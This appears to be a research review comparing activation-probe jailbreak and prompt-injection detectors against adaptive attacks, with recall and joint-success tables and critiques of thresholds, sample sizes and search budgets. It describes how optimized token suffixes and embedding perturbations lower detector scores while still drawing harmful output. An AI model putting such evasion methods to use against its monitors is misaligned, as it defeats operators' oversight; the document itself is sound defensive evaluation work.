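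Some probe designs resisted attacks better than others. When the model had to write SQL, the language of database queries, the inputs that got past the monitors also made it perform worse. Bailey and colleagues call this an obfuscation tax. It would be expected when the change that lowers a monitor's score also disturbs the computation behind the answer. A jailbreak may avoid much of the tax because, unlike a database query, it doesn't need one right answer.

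Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that this attack needs access to the embedding space. Attackers limited to text have had mixed results, with suffixes that evaded some detectors almost every time but rarely got past others.

### Token suffixes against four existing detectors

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four published jailbreak detectors before proposing its own. HSF, the closest to a harmfulness probe, is a small neural network that classifies the activations of the last few tokens at the final layer. HiddenDetect compares the last token's activations with a direction associated with refusal. SaP encloses the activations of safe prompts at one layer within a set of flat boundaries. GradSafe uses the model's gradients instead of its activations.

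The attacker had white-box access to the model and the detector, and adapted suffixes of real tokens to each detector separately. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of 200 benign prompts, and describe a test set of 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts. The table compares recall on ordinary suffixes, which are not adapted to the detector, with recall on adapted ones. The last row is their own detector, MTK.

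| Detector | Llama-2: recall, ordinary suffixes | Llama-2: recall, adapted suffixes | Llama-2: harmful output, adapted suffixes | Vicuna: recall, adapted suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 72% | 85% |

On Llama-2, HiddenDetect flagged 4% of the adapted attacks and 9% of the benign prompts in the same test. HSF's recall fell by only ten points, but it was already low.

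On Vicuna, none of the four existing detectors caught anything, and the suffixes drew harmful output on 81% to 92% of attempts. These results are about as bad for the defender as those Bailey and colleagues obtained with continuous inputs. Restricting attacks to real tokens therefore does not guarantee that detectors will catch some of them. Vicuna's weak safety training probably helped the attacker, because a suffix that has little refusal to overcome can do more to lower the detector's score. On Llama-2, the suffix has to overcome stronger refusal as well as lower the score.

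Zhang and colleagues estimate joint success by multiplying the rate of harmful output by the share of attacks that the detector missed. The product is correct only if the two events are independent. Without that assumption, two rates p₁ and p₂ only limit the joint rate to a range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For HiddenDetect on Llama-2, 81% of attempts produced harmful output and the detector did not flag 96%, so joint success, meaning both at once, was between 77% and 81%. The published estimate of 78% is therefore off by at most about 3 percentage points. For MTK, the rates are 72% and 24%, so joint success could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. The published estimate is 17%, but counting individual prompts could give a much lower or somewhat higher figure.

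### Detectors that follow a prompt through several layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their last-token activations are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. A benign prompt should have benign neighbours at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to resemble malicious prompts at some layers and benign prompts at others. An anomaly detector trained on the rank sequences of benign prompts flags any unusual sequence.

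Its recall on Llama-2 fell from 95% to 76% under adapted suffixes, a much smaller loss than HiddenDetect's or SaP's. An attacker may find it hard to imitate benign prompts at every layer while still drawing a harmful answer. Alternatively, the search may have been worse, because ranks change in jumps and give no useful gradient, so the attacker had to optimize a smooth substitute for the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues count this difficulty as a strength of the design, but suffixes that evade the detector may still exist even if they are harder to find.

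They tried 27 variants of the attack on Llama-2, with 1,000 iterations each, and MTK's recall ranged from 29% to 100%. The variant that lowered recall to 29% drew harmful output on only 21% of attempts. No variant had an estimated rate above 19% for evading MTK and jailbreaking the model together. We would expect these results if the two goals conflict, but a weak search could also produce them.

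Derya and Sunar studied JBShield, a detector that computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. This rule favours the attacker, who needs to lower only one score, whereas evading two probes that can each raise an alarm requires lowering both. On Llama-3-8B, white-box token suffixes got past JBShield and drew harmful output in 53.4% of cases in the strongest test. This excludes 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search found no candidate suffix. Counting them as failures gives 47%.

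Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how closely activations align with the direction associated with refusal, for the last five tokens at each of three layers. It compares the resulting 15 numbers with those of ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts, and flags anything far from both groups. By design, a plain harmful request is not flagged and the operator relies on the model to refuse it, so the replacement is a jailbreak detector rather than a harmfulness probe in the strict sense.

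With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the replacement detector caught all 164 suffixes adapted to JBShield. Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of it. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests. Its searches averaged about 515 of a permitted 600 iterations, roughly 13 times the average of about 40 for the attack on JBShield.

The attack still stopped the model from refusing about 95% of the time. Almost all failures occurred because the detector flagged the prompt. It flagged most of the prompts that jailbroke the model, and every prompt that evaded it also produced a jailbroken answer. Derya and Sunar explain that activations must lie on one side of the refusal measurement to look harmless, while suppressing refusal pushes them toward the other. A change that lowers the detector's score therefore also lowers compliance.

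The successful searches took 181 iterations on average, well under the limit. This suggests that a few requests were easy and the rest much harder, and that most of the failed searches were not close to succeeding when they reached the limit. The harder requests may still have had solutions.

The detector was weaker against attacks that produce readable text than against optimized suffixes. It missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites the request, and 28% of prompts from AutoDAN, though neither attack was adapted to the detector. These miss rates are rough, since each method was tested with only 50 prompts, and they do not measure how many of the missed prompts drew harmful answers. Still, a 7% success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence of how often an attacker could succeed by switching to another. Derya and Sunar did not test continuous inputs,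 which they name as future work.

Reading the activations later might also make evasion harder. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) proposed a probe on the first few tokens that the model generates, when an attack has already started to work. According to a note added to the paper's second version, errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, so the study provides no usable success rates for this design.

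Mitra still maintains the theoretical argument that a detector that checks whether an activation at one layer resembles benign examples cannot flag an attack whose activation does resemble them. This is almost true by definition, however the activation is produced, but how often an attacker can produce one with real tokens has to be measured. The printed argument also includes the claim that a particular kind of attack produces such activations, but that claim relies on the measurements withdrawn in the note.

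### A probe for prompt injection

An injected instruction may ask for something harmless, so success against a prompt-injection probe is defined differently. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a customer-service assistant for a fictional company. An attack succeeded if the model abandoned that role, even if the resulting text was harmless.

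In their main experiment, they looked for the layer at which an intervention could change the outcome. When the model was obeying an injected instruction, they replaced its last-token activation with the average from runs in which it had resisted. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this had little effect up to layer 18 but reversed the model's behaviour in about 90% of cases at layer 24. From the first layer onward, they could read information about whether an attack was present.

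Wen and colleagues then reduced the layer 24 activations from 2,560 numbers to 128 and trained a linear classifier on them. It separated attacks from 100 benign questions with similar vocabulary almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). It detected every attack disguised with simple tricks such as replacing letters with numbers, while a classifier at the first layer detected 13% of them.

It was still vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. A single suffix of tokens, optimized with white-box access and attached to every attack, reduced recall from 1.000 to 0.475 at a 5% false positive rate. Wen and colleagues say that the model remained compliant, but they report neither a compliance rate for this test nor a joint success rate.

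It was therefore not enough for the classifier to read a layer that strongly influences behaviour. The classifier may have learned to detect attacks rather than whether the model would obey them. It may also have read too many directions. In the intervention experiment, changing only eight directions reversed behaviour in 81% of cases. If obedience depends mainly on a few directions, a classifier that reads 128 could respond to many changes that don't affect obedience.

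For comparison, Wen and colleagues ran the same prompts through a text classifier from the security company ProtectAI, whose recall fell only from 0.625 to 0.600. The suffix had been optimized only against the probe, so this result shows that the evasion did not transfer to the text classifier, but it does not show that text classifiers are more robust than activation probes.

The two detectors could still be useful together. If either one could flag a prompt, recall on the suffixed prompts would be at least 60%, since the text classifier alone reached that level, but the combined false positive rate could be as high as 10%.

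Results for injection detectors do not carry over to harmful requests. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a ProtectAI injection detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts and none of the harmful requests. It had learned to recognize attempts to override instructions, which plainly worded harmful requests do not contain. Conversely, a harmfulness probe could miss an injection that asks for something harmless.

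An injection probe's initial recall may come from detecting something other than injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text lengths were enough to pass the standard test for such probes, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model. Standard probes also gave false alarms on 41% to 80% of conversations from which the injection had been removed. Training on matched harmless cases cut this to between 4% and 27% across six open models.

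With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91% before retraining. The attacks they missed therefore fooled both the agent and the probe. But none of the attacks targeted the probe, so these figures don't bound the success rate of an attacker who adapts to it.

### Why a small perturbation can do worse than a token substitution

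In Thapliyal's tests of a detector on direct requests, a small embedding perturbation failed but token substitutions nearly always succeeded. A single substitution can move an embedding much farther than the perturbation was allowed to. Neither attack used a soft prompt, so this result doesn't contradict the rule that the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best suffix.

Neither the white-box nor the score-only version of the substitution attack ever evaded the detector when a published jailbreak template surrounded the request. Thapliyal suggests this happens because a template spreads the harmful signal over many positions. But in the study's analysis of individual tokens, the template text added less to the score than the request did, and sometimes lowered it.

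A simpler explanation is the search budget: the attacker could make only ten substitutions, and the detector averages over the whole prompt. Ten substitutions can replace half of a 20-token prompt but only 5% of a 200-token prompt. A longer search might have evaded the detector on the templates as well.

Thapliyal also proved robustness for a much smaller classifier of toxic comments. For each comment, the method computes the full range of scores that perturbations within a given radius could produce. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the threshold, no perturbation of that size can change the classification. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

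However, the guarantee is narrow. At the smallest radius in the main comparison, it covered 59% of the comments that the constrained classifier labelled correctly, compared with 41% for an unconstrained version. That radius is smaller than the distance a typical typo moves an embedding. At ten times the radius, which begins to reach the distance between close synonyms, coverage fell to 26% for the constrained classifier and 0.3% for the unconstrained one. The proof does not apply to the detector that the token substitutions evaded.

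### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the results under attack. Joint success is a percentage of attempts, except for the original JBShield, where it is a percentage of the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix.

| Detector and source | What it looks for | Attacker's input | Recall under attack | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probes, Bailey and colleagues | Harmfulness | Continuous | 0% | About 90%, inferred from the two rates |
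| Four earlier detectors, Zhang and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Token suffixes | 0–28% on Llama-2, 0% on Vicuna | Estimated 48–78% on Llama-2, 81–92% on Vicuna |
| MTK, Zhang and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Token suffixes | 76% on Llama-2, 85% on Vicuna | Estimated 17% and 13% |
| JBShield, Derya and Sunar | Jailbreaks | Token suffixes | 0% | 53% |
| Rebuilt detector, Derya and Sunar | Jailbreaks | Token suffixes | Not reported | 7% |
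| Layer-24 probe, Wen and colleagues | Prompt injection | One universal token suffix | 47.5% | Not reported |
| Embedding detector, Thapliyal | Harmful requests | Small perturbation | 100% | Not measured |
| Embedding detector, Thapliyal | Harmful requests | Token substitutions | 0–7% on direct requests, 100% in templates | Not measured |

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the five detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same model, with the same requests, type of attack and rule for setting the threshold. Even so, the actual false positive rates on Llama-2 ranged from 3% to 9%. The two detectors in *Revisiting JBShield* also share a model, a source of requests and a judge of harmfulness. Measured over all 100 requests, joint success was 47% against one detector and 7% against the other.

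The prompt-injection study allows a fair comparison of the layer-24 probe's recall before and after the attack, but not of the probe with the text classifier. Thapliyal tested both kinds of attack against the same detector, but the attacks differed greatly in how freely they could change the input, and he used 20 prompts for one and 30 for the other.

The 0% recall in the first row and the 47.5% in the sixth come from different probes that detect different things, and the attack in the sixth row also used one suffix for all prompts. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the protection that real tokens give. Measuring that would require the same probe, model and requests, with added inputs of the same length in the same position and a similar search effort for both attacks.

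The token results probably differ partly because the attacks had different goals. Thapliyal required only that the attack avoid detection. The other studies also required the model to comply, which rules out many inputs that a detector would miss.

The type of detector matters at least as much. JBShield let the attacker choose which of two scores to lower. HSF, SaP and the injection probe each relied on a single layer. MTK and the rebuilt detector, which both compare activations across several layers, kept joint success lowest. Using several layers may help, but it isn't enough by itself, since HiddenDetect also read several layers and almost always failed. HiddenDetect averaged or summed its measurements into a single similarity to refusal, whereas MTK and the rebuilt detector look for an unusual combination of activations across layers.

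### How thresholds, samples and search budgets change the apparent drop

The same attack can look mild or severe depending on the threshold. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack lowers every harmful score by 1.

| False positive rate | Recall before | Recall after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 88% | 11 points |
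| 5% | 91% | 64% | 27 points |
| 1% | 75% | 37% | 38 points |

The attack moves the scores equally in all three rows, but a stricter limit on false alarms puts the threshold closer to the harmful scores, so more of them cross it. Recall can be 100% before the attack even when those scores are already close to the threshold.

The rebuilt detector caught all 164 of the suffixes made for JBShield at a 5% false positive rate, but only 133 (81%) at 1%. Derya and Sunar report the adaptive attack only at 5%. Joint success would probably exceed 7% at a 1% false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator with many benign users would need.

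Thapliyal ran the attacks with the threshold at zero, where the detector also flagged 56% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects. Raising the threshold to 2.46 would cut this to 1%, which real users could tolerate, and still catch 99% of unmodified attacks. But it would also make the detector easier to evade, because the requests in the perturbation test scored 3.68 on average, and an attacker would have to lower that by only about 1.2 instead of 3.7.

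*When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the best threshold for an activation probe varied widely depending on which dataset was held out of training. Kale and Vishwanath likewise found that detection in new applications depended on how they set the threshold. A probe tested at a 5% false positive rate may therefore have quite a different rate in deployment.

Small samples also add uncertainty. If 5 of 100 benign prompts exceed the threshold, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. In the prompt-injection study, both detectors' recall figures before and after the adaptive attack are multiples of 1/40, which suggests that recall was measured on about 40 attacks. If so, the probe caught 19 of 40 after the adaptive attack, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 33% to 63%. The text classifier's drop in recall from 0.625 to 0.600 would mean that it missed one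 more prompt.

A similar pattern appears in the 27 attack variants on MTK. All but three of the recall figures match multiples of 1/21 to two decimal places, so these tests may have used about 21 attacks each. The 76% in the main comparison is one of these figures, even though the test set is described as having 500 attacks. The confidence interval would be about 72% to 80% with 500 attacks, but 55% to 89% with 21. MTK would still differ from the weakest detectors with either sample size, but 21 attacks would be too few to tell exactly how large MTK's loss is.

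Low success rates from small tests are just as uncertain. Thapliyal's perturbation failed on all 20 prompts, but if one prompt in eight were vulnerable, a sample of 20 would contain no vulnerable prompts about 7% of the time. The attack on the rebuilt detector succeeded 7 times in 100, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%.

The data used to calibrate a detector can also change the results. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind and repeated the attack, the attack's success rate varied from 44% to 64%, with no steady trend. So a ten-point difference between two detectors that were each calibrated once could easily be noise.

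The search budget determines how much of a weakness the attack finds. Derya and Sunar allowed 600 iterations per request and Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000, but these numbers are comparable only if each iteration tests a similar number of candidates. The results also depend on which attack is reported. For each detector, Zhang and colleagues tuned the balance between jailbreaking and evasion to produce the most harmful output, not to reach the highest estimated joint success. For MTK, a different type of attack reached an estimated 19%, compared with 17% for the one in their main comparison.

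The injection attack used one suffix for every prompt, so suffixes fitted to individual prompts could have lowered recall further. The search may also have been weak. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues optimized a universal suffix to make the injections more effective, without considering any detector, but the share of prompts on which the model obeyed the injected instructions fell from 28% to 10%. They do not treat this as evidence of robustness, and the same caution applies to the 47.5% recall that remained after the adaptive attack.
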